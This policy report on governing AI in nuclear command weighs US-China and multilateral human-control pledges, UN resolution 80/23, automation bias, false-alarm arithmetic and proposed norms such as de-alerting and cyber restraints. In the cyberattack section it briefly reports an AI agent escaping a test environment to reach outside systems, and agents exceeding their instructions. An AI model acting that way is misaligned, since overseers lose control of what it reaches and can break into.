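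Tsinghua's CISS has run a similar dialogue with Europeans, organised with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva. They held four meetings in 2024 and 2025 and have since held a fifth. Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one scenario in which decision-support software mistakes a civilian ship for a military one, and the countries involved have no standard procedure for resolving the mistake. The participants recommended slowing down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages so that people have time to think. This advice would also be sensible for nuclear command, which the summary does not discuss.

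The summary also recommends inviting defence and foreign-policy officials as observers. If they came in a private capacity, the dialogue would be close to Track 1.5. The organisers evidently thought that talks without officials were not reaching governments well enough.

### What reached governments

Kimmel cites a count by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, of 12 Track II dialogues on AI safety between China and the West. Kimmel also asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six people involved in Track II or AI safety work, to rate 12 possible topics for an official dialogue. The second group was more optimistic about nearly all of them. The former officials gave only two topics, one of them nuclear risk, a better than even chance of productive talks.

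The answers of thirteen people from one diplomat's network are weak evidence, but they fit what happened between 2019 and 2024, when experts agreed on many points and the US and Chinese presidents adopted one of them, on nuclear weapons. No Indian team takes part in any of the four processes below.

| Process | Organisers' label | Main output | Traceable official result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings-Tsinghua, since October 2019 | Track II | Parallel glossaries, crisis scenarios, expert agreement on human control of nuclear launch | The Lima statement contains the same principle, but no public evidence shows that the dialogue caused it |
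| Normandy P5 Initiative, since 2021 | Experts' roundtables | Organisers' summaries with principles and proposals | None, despite consultations with the P5's disarmament ambassadors |
| US-China talks in Thailand, May 2024 | Track 2 | Draft standards for testing military AI and investigating accidents | A meeting with Pentagon officials; no known policy |
| Tsinghua and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, since 2024 | Track II | Scenarios and proposed confidence-building measures, none specific to nuclear command | None |

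## What have states promised about human control?

At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Britain, France, China and India. The statement shared by China and the United States covers only that decision, while the American, British and French pledges also cover the information that leads to it and the steps that carry it out. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for human control over whole nuclear command systems, but no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

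### The texts, phrase by phrase

Under the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, the United States must keep a person "in the loop" for every action that is "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. That covers both what the president learns before deciding, such as a missile warning, and what happens afterwards, such as sending the order. The review is the only one of these texts that explicitly mentions the decision to end nuclear use.

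In a joint pledge with the United States in 2022, Britain and France used almost the same words as the American promise, but committed to "human control and involvement" instead of a human in the loop. A system that acted by itself while an officer watched and could step in might satisfy the joint pledge, but it would break the American promise.

The three governments repeated the joint pledge on 31 October 2025. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three, commits them to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapon employment". There has been no new US posture review since 2022, so this statement is the best public evidence that the wider American pledge continued after the Biden administration.

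The Lima statement of November 2024 is much narrower. Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly resolution usually called 80/23, quotes those words in its preamble. The Lima statement does not mention informing or executing that decision. A government could let software detect an attack, judge it real, draft the options and transmit the order without breaching the statement, as long as a person made the choice. Trump and Xi returned to human control of military AI in November 2026 but published no joint wording, so the Lima statement is still the text to compare.

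China's white paper on arms control, published a year after Lima, went back to saying that "relevant weapon systems" should remain under human control. This could be broader than the Lima commitment, because it covers systems rather than a single decision, but it could also mean very little, because it does not specify which systems are relevant. The wording does not withdraw what Xi agreed to in Lima.

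India made its clearest statement on 3 November 2025 in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee. Its delegate said that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). This is more direct than India's 2026 speeches, which were about military AI in general. Its scope is almost the same as that of the Lima statement, so China and India have each publicly accepted the same narrow rule, though they have not agreed on it with each other.

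Resolution 80/23, which is not legally binding, is broader. It demands human control and oversight over the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons", whether or not they contain AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that affirm and put into practice the principle that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Under the resolution, states should voluntarily tell the relevant forums how they are applying the principle, without compromising their national security.

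| | Warning and intelligence | Options and advice | The decision | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | If critical | If critical | Yes | If critical |
| British and French pledge | If critical | If critical | Yes | If critical |
| Lima statement, 2024 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Indian statement, 2025 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, though Lima covers it | Unclear |
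| Resolution 80/23 | Within the command system | Within the command system | Yes | Yes |

The resolution is narrower than the Western pledges in one respect. It does not cover a language model in an ordinary intelligence office, even if the president reads the model's summary. The American pledge does cover it if the summary was "critical to informing" the decision. But each government judges for itself what is critical, and could easily decide that a summary is not.

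None of these texts covers what one state's AI does to another state's nuclear forces, such as hunting for its submarines.

### The vote on resolution 80/23

Mexico led the drafting of the resolution and began consultations in July 2025. When presenting the text, it stressed that the resolution would cost nothing and create no new mechanism (United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). The committee approved the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, 2025; Bjertén and Varella, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, 2025).

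The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Russia, North Korea, Israel, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to an RSIS commentary. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained in the committee.

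The support came from states without nuclear weapons, and some of them had reservations. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious in an attempt to win over nuclear-armed states, which "still elected to turn their back". Switzerland also voted in favour but complained that the text did not address what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons and was vague about next steps. Australia hoped the resolution would send a "demand signal" to nuclear-armed states, but wanted more in it about AI's opportunities.

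The resolution put the subject on the provisional agenda for the Assembly's next session, in autumn 2026. It is unclear whether the Assembly voted on a follow-up resolution then.

### Why the nuclear-armed states held back

The United States, Britain and France objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. This is a fair description of the text. Its preamble welcomes AI, but only for uses that help disarmament, such as verification. It does not mention the faster warning or more reliable communications that military officers hope for.

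The three Western governments voted against a resolution whose main demand resembles their own pledge and whose preamble quotes that pledge with approval. Their complaint about balance does not explain why they voted against it rather than abstaining. Japan also wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, and India said that AI might improve nuclear command and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology, but both abstained.

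RSIS suggests that the opponents wanted to stop even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their conduct. That seems likely, because a government can interpret its own pledge as it likes, but if the Assembly demands the pledge, 118 other governments have a reason to ask how it is being kept.

The American vote also fits a wider change of policy. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a general resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but voted against this one, warning of "centralized control over a critical technology". *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) connects this reversal with President Trump's aim of American dominance in AI. China and India neither opposed the general resolution nor abstained on it, so their caution in the other vote seems to be more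 about nuclear weapons than about UN discussion of military AI.

Russia's objections were more fundamental. Its delegate called it "counterproductive" to separate AI in nuclear command from the rest of strategic stability, and wanted the discussion held mainly among nuclear-armed states. He also called the initiative premature, arguing that states do not agree on what AI is or what human control means, and that any commitment would therefore be speculative and open to many interpretations.

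This last point has some merit, because the resolution does not define "control" or "oversight". India, which abstained, and Switzerland, which voted in favour, both had related concerns. But waiting for definitions could take a very long time. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes talks on lethal autonomous weapons that have gone on for more than ten years without an agreed definition of the weapons. The experts in those talks use a "working characterization" instead, and they still disagree about it.

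According to RSIS, Pakistan objected that the resolution left out nuclear risks from AI beyond the command system. It also objected that the text overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states run their command systems and how much they disclose. Addressing the first objection would make the resolution broader and addressing the second would make it more flexible, so it would be hard to satisfy Pakistan without upsetting another state.

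China's reasons are known only second-hand. RSIS describes them as similar to those of the other nuclear-armed states, which is imprecise because those states differ so much. The call to publish policies and report on them may also have bothered Beijing. At the same session, a Chinese delegate objected to making nuclear transparency a uniform standard, although he was talking about a different resolution.

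*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, calls the resolution a cautious move towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry and by the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. The debate at least led India, which had said very little on the subject, to make a plain public statement.

### The REAIM declarations

States have also tried to agree on military AI outside the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, in 2023. Each summit has produced a voluntary document for governments to endorse.

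The United States and China both endorsed a general "call to action" at the first military AI summit, in The Hague. In September 2024 the United States endorsed the Seoul summit's "blueprint for action", but China did not. Neither joined the declaration at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation there, promoted China's idea of "human-centered military artificial intelligence" and called on all countries to be prudent.

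Differences in wording may explain why China refused the Seoul blueprint in September but agreed in Lima in November. The blueprint called for human control and involvement in nuclear employment in terms close to the British and French pledge, which covers the actions that inform and execute a decision. The Lima agreement covered only the decision itself. China may therefore have accepted a narrower promise without changing its mind. It may also have preferred to make that promise to Washington rather than at a summit led by two American allies.

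India endorsed neither the 2023 nor the 2024 document. Its position in the talks on autonomous weapons suggests why. Bruun and colleagues report that India had reservations about a proposed standard of human control. India and Israel asked whether the standard would apply during a system's design and deployment or only during its use. A government with this concern would probably also dislike a declaration that promises human control in general terms.

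REAIM is a weak basis for talks among the three countries because the United States and China have gone from supporting its documents to declining them, and India has never supported them. The three are closer on the single sentence about who decides on nuclear use.

### What "human control" asks of the human

Most of the diplomatic work on human control has been about autonomous weapons. Some states want "meaningful human control", which Bruun and colleagues take to imply that a person constantly makes analytical decisions. Others say the human involvement needed depends on the situation. In 2025 the compromise phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" gained support. Austria and Pakistan think international humanitarian law already implies such control and judgment, while the United States calls them useful guidance but not a legal requirement.

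Most states liked having both "judgement" and "control" in the phrase because the words mean different things. Control means that nothing happens unless a person wants it to, while judgement means that the person is able to work out whether it should happen. The distinction is also useful for nuclear decisions. An American president has a great deal of control, because nobody else can order a launch, but has very little room for judgement if given only six minutes and one machine-written assessment.

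The official nuclear pledges are mostly about control. A person "in the loop" can approve or refuse, but the phrase doesn't specify what that person must know. "Involvement" is looser, and could mean that an officer glances at a computer's alert and passes it on. "Oversight", the resolution's word, suggests watching a system over time and correcting it, which might include testing and maintenance long before a crisis. "Oversight" and the Western pledge's "informing" come closest to requiring judgement, because a person who really controls the information has to assess it.

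António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has urged all states with nuclear weapons to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision on nuclear use. China, India and the Western powers now say they accept at least this much. This commitment would usefully rule out a machine that launches weapons by itself. But it would not have helped much in 1983 if Stanislav Petrov had believed his computer's false warning of a missile attack, because his superiors would still have made the decision.

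### Automation bias

A person can have the power to approve or refuse a machine's recommendation and still do little more than follow it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested this with students in a flight simulator. All the students had to watch gauges and respond to certain events, and some also had a computer aid that monitored the gauges and recommended what to do. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always right.

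When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time. Students who had only the gauges responded correctly to the same events 97 per cent of the time. Students with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations, even when their training and the gauges contradicted those recommendations.

Missile-warning officers train hard for false alarms, so they may do better than the students did, but the experiment still suggests that having a human in the loop is not enough. The students had the correct information in front of them and the power to act on it, and they did worse because they also had a machine to help them.

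A later experiment suggests that the effect depends on how much people know about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew more. Senior leaders who have used a chatbot and read a briefing or two may well belong to the middle group.

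RSIS adds that an AI's recommendation can look more objective than a colleague's, which makes people under pressure more likely to rely on it. Resolution 80/23 also mentions automation bias, but treats it as a problem in the machine, one that affects "training data and algorithmic design". In the experiments, the bias came at least as much from the person reading the output, and better data would not remove it. A more accurate system could even make it worse, because people would have fewer chances to catch its errors.

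### How often would an alarm be real?

Even a very good warning system can produce mostly false alarms, because real nuclear attacks are so rare. Some invented numbers show why.

Suppose a system screens 1,000 ambiguous events a year, such as rocket launches, fires and odd reflections. It mistakes one harmless event in 10,000 for an attack, so it raises a false alarm about once every ten years. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, and that the system detects 99 per cent of real attacks.

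Over 1,000 years, this system would raise about 100 false alarms and one real one. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore

0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 0.1) ≈ 1%

where 0.00099 is the expected number of real alarms per year (0.001 × 0.99) and 0.1 is the expected number of false ones (1,000 ÷ 10,000).

Even if AI cut false alarms tenfold and detected real attacks just as well as before, about ten out of every eleven alarms would still be false.

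| | False alarms in 1,000 years | Real alarms in 1,000 years | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 100 | About 1 | About 1% |
| AI cuts false alarms tenfold | 10 | About 1 | About 9% |
| AI cuts false alarms a hundredfold | 1 | About 1 | About 50% |

An officer who hears that the system is right about 9,999 out of 10,000 harmless events still doesn't know how many alarms turn out to be attacks, because that also depends on how likely an attack was in the first place. Assuming that an alarm is almost certainly real would be an understandable but serious mistake, and people commonly make it with rare events.

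The likelihood of an attack changes with politics. If a severe crisis raised the yearly chance to 1 in 10, an alarm from the original system would be real about half the time. A crisis would probably also produce more ambiguous events, as both sides moved forces and tested equipment, which would lower the share of alarms that were real. Sensors cannot measure how likely a rival is to attack. Petrov doubted the 1983 alarm partly because of this sort of reasoning.

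Automation bias can cancel out the improvement. Suppose officers using the original system catch nine out of ten false alarms, so that 10 of the 100 reach the country's leader. The better system produces 10 false alarms in 1,000 years, and if the officers stay as sceptical as before, just one reaches the leader. But nobody working there will ever have seen the system fail, so they may stop questioning it. If they pass on every alarm, the leader gets 10 false ones, as many as before, and the officers are more confident that each one is real.

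### When the machine chooses what people see

Officers can catch a false alarm only if they have something to check it against. Suppose a separate radar monitors the same event, wrongly confirms a false alarm 1 time in 100 and detects a real attack 99 per cent of the time. If the radar confirms an alarm from the original system, the chance of a real attack rises from about 1 per cent to about 50 per cent. If the radar detects nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. In this example, adding an ordinary second sensor helps more than making the first one ten times better.

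This works only if the two sensors fail for different reasons. The training tape of 1979, for example, could have fooled every display that relied on the same computer. Software that combines satellite and radar data into a single confidence score creates a similar problem, because its users may no longer be able to see that the satellite data indicated an attack and the radar data did not.

The same thing can happen more slowly with intelligence. If an AI sorts 10,000 reports and passes on 20, the analysts can question those 20 but will not know what was in the other 9,980. A report that a rival's leaders are on holiday with their families might be the best evidence against an attack, but the software might drop it because it does not mention missiles. Everyone from the analyst to the president could then use careful human judgement and still reach the wrong conclusion.

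All of these cases would count as human control under the Lima statement. Under the American, British and French pledge, the answer would depend on whether sorting and combining reports are actions "critical to informing" a decision. They probably should count, since they determine what the leader believes. But a person couldn't practically approve each of thousands of discarded reports, so a government that meant to keep the pledge would need another way to keep people in control of the filter, such as regular checks of what it discards.

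## Which other norms have been proposed?

Experts have proposed several norms that go beyond a promise that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They would limit cyberattacks by AI, keep the riskiest models out of nuclear command, set a maximum acceptable chance of accidental launch, forbid automatic pre-emptive strikes, give leaders more time to decide, or write some of this into a treaty. The norms that would reduce danger the most tend to require governments to give up the most secrecy or military capability, so those that require smaller concessions are probably better candidates for early talks.

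Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that these steps would not restrain AI development in either country. Each norm discussed here would restrain something a government does or might do.

### AI-initiated cyberattacks

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University each proposed that the United States and China limit cyberattacks that no person has ordered. Both have taken part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, and their proposals appeared together in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026), Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the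 other country's nuclear command network (NC3) or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit red lines forbidding AI to attack nuclear command systems autonomously or decide by itself to use nuclear weapons. He also wants the two countries to share a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same phrase to justify different amounts of autonomy.

An AI agent could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and then break into a command network. The country that owns the network might have minutes to work out whether its rival had attacked. In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin cites a recent case in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and reached outside infrastructure. Gryazin notes that the case shows agents sometimes reach systems they weren't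 directed to, though it doesn't show that a language model could get into a nuclear command system.

Sisson's rule is narrower than it may sound. Each government could still attack the other's command network, as long as a person started the attack. An earlier group of American and Chinese experts considered a much broader ban. Levite, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*, report on four years of joint work by the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. The group explored a promise not to intrude into the core of the other side's NC3 by cyber means at all, even to spy, because a country that finds an intruder in its network cannot easily tell spying from preparation for an attack. The promise could take several forms:

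- The two governments agree on a general description of core NC3, such as command posts and early-warning satellites, and put all of it off limits.
- Each government gives the other a list of the systems it wants left alone.
- Neither discloses anything in advance. A government that finds an intruder in a core system tells the suspected culprit, which must withdraw at once or give a reassuring explanation.

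The last version requires states to disclose the least at the start, but a complaint would still reveal that the system matters and that its owner can detect the intrusion. Any of these promises could also lapse once fighting began.

Chinese experts in the group generally welcomed the idea. They thought it would reduce the pressure on China to build more nuclear weapons and keep them on higher alert. They also doubted that China could attack American NC3 as effectively as the United States could attack China's, so China would give up little. Most of the American experts thought the promise inadvisable or impractical. They assumed that China would start any war, and wanted the United States to keep the ability to stop China from escalating it. They also doubted that China would keep the promise, and neither side could easily check whether the other was keeping it.

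Jiang (2025), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, writes that the group's points never became part of US-China policy. The 2026 proposals avoid most of the American objection, because the United States would keep its cyber weapons and lose only the option of letting software decide when to use them. But Baptista and Chen report that neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

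Two problems remain. First, the victim of an attack may be unable to tell whether a person or a machine started it, and so whether anyone broke the rule. Second, an AI agent that a person sends against an ordinary target might spread into a nuclear system, and technically a human would have started that operation. A useful rule would have to cover where an agent may go as well as who launches it. Levite and colleagues do suggest that governments take extra care to stop cyber operations from spreading into core NC3.

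The 2021 group suggested that only the top leaders who can authorise nuclear use should be allowed to order a deliberate attack on NC3, including a cyberattack. Adding this to Sisson's rule would be a small change, and would mean that a junior operator's approval was not enough.

Jiang's essay goes further than the September proposals, suggesting that China and the United States explore a promise not to attack the AI inside each other's NC3 at all, including by corrupting its training data. This would protect warning systems from deliberate deception, but many parts of NC3 also serve conventional forces, and Jiang does not say how an attacker would tell which ones to avoid. The promise would also revive the American worry about giving up a wartime option.

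### A moratorium on high-risk models

Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, proposed that the P5 stop putting the riskiest AI models into the most sensitive parts of NC3. The study grew out of workshops with experts from all five countries. It focused mainly on large language models and similar systems.

To decide which uses are too risky, Saltini suggested looking at both the model and the job.

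| Factor | What makes a use riskier |
|---|---|
| Transparency | People cannot tell how the model reached its output |
| Generality, performance and scale | The model does many tasks well and improves as it grows |
| Reliability | The model makes confident errors, is vulnerable to cyberattack or does not reliably follow human aims |
| Place in NC3 | Low: message routing, training. Moderate: sensor data, cyber defence. High: identifying targets, suggesting action in a crisis. Very high: autonomous retaliation |
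| Autonomy | The system needs less human supervision |

Saltini counts better performance as a risk because larger and more capable models fail in new ways that are harder to understand. The scheme would probably allow an opaque model that finds the best route for messages, but not a language model that recommends a response to an attack.

This is not yet a working score, because the factors have no weights and there is no cut-off. Rating the analysis of sensor data as only moderate impact also looks too lenient, because a false report of incoming missiles could start there, as one did in the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

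AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that militaries are adopting AI quickly but not for nuclear decisions. If that is right, a moratorium would mostly ban things nobody is doing. But states would then give up very little by agreeing to it, and American commanders have said they want AI to support decisions even if it doesn't make them.

Saltini co-wrote a more serious criticism a year later. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) argue that excluding certain types of advanced AI does not guarantee a lower risk of accidental nuclear use and can create a false sense of security. A country could obey the moratorium and keep an older warning system that makes more mistakes. They also worry that fixed rules cannot keep up with new ways for AI to fail.

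Perry World House argues that militaries absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement made now could stay relevant for years even if the newest models change every few months. This partly answers the worry about speed, but not the point about older systems. A moratorium could still at least stop a government from adding a poorly understood model in a hurry.

It is also unclear when the moratorium would end. Saltini wanted it to last until the models became "entirely interpretable" and their other technical risks were solved. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, writes that no technique could yet make large, complex models interpretable without reducing their performance. A pause with the original condition might therefore never end. The later paper puts more emphasis on thresholds and identifying high-risk uses. This seems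 more practical because a government could then approve a model for one use without approving it for all others.

### A number for accidental launch

Saltini and Pan instead propose limiting the chance of an accident and letting each state decide how to stay below the limit. They give the example of keeping the risk of accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10 million per year. A state could use AI or not, as long as its whole system met the target.

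The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission once relied mainly on lists of required safety features. By 1986 it had also set a benchmark for results, which was that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. Engineers estimate such risks with event trees, which follow a fault through each safeguard that might stop it and multiply the chances that the safeguards fail.

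Some invented numbers show how this might work for a missile warning.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI reports an attack that isn't happening | 1 in 10 per year |
| Other sensors fail to correct it | 1 in 100 |
| Warning officers pass it on | 1 in 10 |
| The leader orders a launch | 1 in 1,000 |

The yearly risk from this fault is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0000001, or 1 in 10 million.

This single fault would use up the whole allowance, and a real assessment would have to add every other fault that could lead to a launch. But the tree also shows which safeguards matter. The risk would rise fivefold if officers came to trust the AI and passed on half of its false alarms, and a hundredfold if the other sensors fed their data through the same faulty software and so corrected nothing. A promise to keep a human in the loop would not reveal either problem.

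But nobody knows the real numbers, least of all the chance that a frightened leader orders a launch. Eighty years without an accidental launch can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a constant yearly risk above about 4 per cent, and the proposed limit is hundreds of thousands of times lower than that. A government could therefore reach almost any answer it wanted by changing a few assumptions that its rivals could not see.

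Saltini and Pan accept that these methods handle human and organisational failures poorly, and that governments may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence. They think trying would still be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees on its own. That is a good argument for research, but it doesn't make the number usable as a norm.

Their broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war, may be easier to apply. A military could run the same simulated false alarms through its command system with and without the AI, and compare how many reached the leaders who can order a launch. It would not need to know exactly how often leaders order launches, but it would have to check whether the AI made them more likely to believe a false alarm.

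### Automatic pre-emption

The Geneva roundtables of the Normandy P5 Initiative led to a longer list of restrictions. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), written with the Strategic Foresight Group, proposes that the P5 promise not to use AI to falsify data in each other's nuclear systems, not to spread poisoned datasets, and not to launch cyberattacks on NC3 or crisis communication channels. The P5 would also avoid building AI that could start a pre-emptive strike by itself because an algorithm predicted an attack.

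Such predictions would be especially unreliable because a model would have so little real data to learn from. An automatic system might also act on a prediction immediately, when a leader could have doubted it and waited.

A ban on automatic pre-emption would go further than requiring human control over nuclear use, which already rules out the nuclear version. The framework's wording could also cover a conventional missile strike or a cyberattack on a rival's launchers, which the Lima statement of 2024 does not. But the ban would probably add little until militaries automate more of their conventional forces, and no government is known to want a system that pre-empts automatically.

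The framework also recommends an air gap, meaning no network connection, between the launch command and the systems that provide warnings and advice. This would stop faulty software from sending an order straight to launch crews, but a president could still believe a false warning of attack from the same software. Governments could build the air gap without showing it to anyone, so adopting it would reveal little about their systems.

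Other parts of the framework are less realistic. It says that any demand for transparency about algorithms may be "utopian", but still recommends that all five countries publish nuclear doctrines that cover AI in NC3. It also suggests that a government might deny the risks to win public support for heavy spending on the technology.

Jiang suggests a related ban on nuclear weapons aboard unmanned platforms. China and the United States would begin by not deploying such platforms in disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, then consult other countries about a global ban and eventually a treaty. This would avoid a crisis over a nuclear-armed drone that had lost contact with its operators. The ban would need to define "unmanned platform" carefully, since ballistic missiles also have no crew.

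### More time to decide

Governments could also make AI's mistakes less dangerous by giving leaders more time to notice them. De-alerting makes nuclear forces slower to launch, for example by storing warheads apart from missiles. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), better known as the Rome Declaration, calls on nuclear-armed states to lower alert levels, extend decision time and move away from launch on warning.

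In Blair's reconstruction of a Russian missile attack, the American president has about seven minutes to deliberate. If the land-based missiles needed hours to prepare, ordering their launch within those seven minutes would be pointless, and the president could wait to see whether any warheads arrived. This norm protects against more kinds of error than any of the others, because it would help with a false alarm from any source, whether AI, a training tape or sunlight on clouds.

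De-alerting would also weaken one of the main reasons for using AI. The Future of Life Institute points out that faster analysis gives a country more time to think if its rival is slower. If both speed up, neither gains an advantage, and both may leave more of the decision to software.

The usual objection to de-alerting is that missiles that cannot launch quickly are easier to destroy. In a crisis, the first country to make its missiles ready again might also appear to be preparing an attack, giving its rival a reason to hurry. Supporters can reply that submarines could still retaliate. But if AI made submarines easier to find, governments would become less willing to de-alert just when they most needed the extra time.

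The norm's requirements would differ by country. Saltini's 2023 study says that China is assumed to keep its warheads and missiles apart in peacetime, but it also describes warnings that China may be moving to launch on warning. For China, the norm might therefore mostly be a promise to keep its existing practice. Levite and colleagues gave examples of reassurances that either country could offer: not attaching warheads to missiles, not giving local commanders authority to launch, and not practising launch on warning.

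Jiang reports that some Chinese experts see no first use as a more fundamental solution, because it would simplify nuclear command and reduce time pressure. The argument is only partly convincing, because a country that has promised not to strike first could still launch on a false warning, believing it was retaliating.

Fail-safe reviews are a smaller step that Jiang, Gryazin and the Rome Declaration support. Each government would examine its own safeguards against unauthorised or mistaken use, and repeat the review as it added AI. Gryazin wants the reviews to test whether someone could corrupt the AI's data or outputs, and whether people could still interrupt it. He also argues that leaders should at least know which assessments came from AI, and have the time and authority to disregard them. A government could do all of this in secret, but that would do little to reassure its rivals.

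### The Rome Declaration's treaty

In the Rome Declaration, participants at a Vatican conference held from 14 to 16 July 2026 called for an international treaty to prohibit the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, so that humans keep meaningful control. More than 200 people attended, including Nobel laureates, nuclear experts, religious leaders and AI specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Clarke (2026) in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

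A treaty would be harder to abandon than a sentence in a summit statement. It could also cover warning and decision support, not just the launch decision, depending on what "reckless" means. The declaration does not define the word, and no government is likely to describe its own use of AI as reckless. Negotiators could start from Saltini's factors and prohibit specific combinations, such as an opaque model that suggests nuclear options in a crisis. They would then face all the disagreements about what to prohibit, which the declaration avoids.

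The political obstacle is even larger. No nuclear-armed state voted for General Assembly resolution 80/23, which is not binding and is less demanding than a treaty would be. Other countries could write a treaty without them, but like the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, it would not bind any state that has a nuclear command system.

Gryazin thinks the treaty deserves serious consideration but will take time, so he suggests voluntary measures in the meantime. His model is the Vienna Document, under which European and other states exchange military information and announce major military activities in advance. An AI version could begin with countries exchanging their principles for human control. Such measures might make a treaty easier to negotiate later, although governments could use them as an excuse not to negotiate one.

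### Which norms are worth the price?

None of these proposals includes an estimate of how much danger it would remove, so the ranking in the table is a judgement. The ranking assumes that governments keep their promises. Governments' sacrifices include both the secrets they would have to reveal and the military options they would lose.

| Norm | Danger removed (1 = most) | Cost to the state (1 = least) | Main reason |
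|---|---|---|---|
| De-alerting | 1 | 7 | Helps with false alarms from any source, but gives up prompt launch |
| No cyber intrusion into core NC3 | 2 | 6 | Protects warning and command, but gives up intelligence and a wartime option |
| Moratorium on high-risk models | 3 | 4 | Keeps unreliable advice away from leaders, but gives up possible gains in speed |
| Treaty on reckless integration | 4 | 5 | Might do as much as the moratorium, but has no agreed scope and would be legally binding |
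| No AI-initiated cyberattack on NC3 | 5 | 2 | Prevents one kind of accident and leaves human-ordered attacks available |
| Numerical safety threshold | 6 | 3 | Could remove much more danger if anyone could measure the risk |
| No automatic pre-emption | 7 | 1 | Rules out a system that no state is known to want |

The proposals rank in nearly opposite order on the two tests, which helps explain why governments have found it easiest to promise the things that matter least. But the moratorium does better than the treaty on both tests, at least while "reckless" remains undefined, and the ban on AI-initiated cyberattacks does better than the numerical threshold on both.

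That ban looks like the best place for US-China talks to start. It deals with a danger that grows as AI agents become more capable, and neither military would have to describe its command network or give up a weapon. A moratorium limited to models that suggest nuclear options or judge whether an attack is real would be a sensible next step. It would remove more danger, but American commanders would have to give up some of the decision support they say they want.

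De-alerting is harder to assess because the amount of change it requires varies so much by country. The United States would have to change how it operates its land-based missiles, while China might only have to keep doing what many analysts think it has done for decades. If China has already moved towards launch on warning, that difference is disappearing, and the norm becomes harder for Beijing to accept with each year of delay.

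## What keeps the United States and China from a fuller agreement?

In 2026 the United States and China started an official dialogue on AI and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government has published a text of the November agreement or described a role for the dialogue or the channel in nuclear command. Disputes over Taiwan, nuclear arsenals and AI chips make a fuller agreement harder to reach. These disputes have not stopped the two governments from discussing AI, but have mostly kept those discussions separate from talks on nuclear weapons.

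### The official record of 2026

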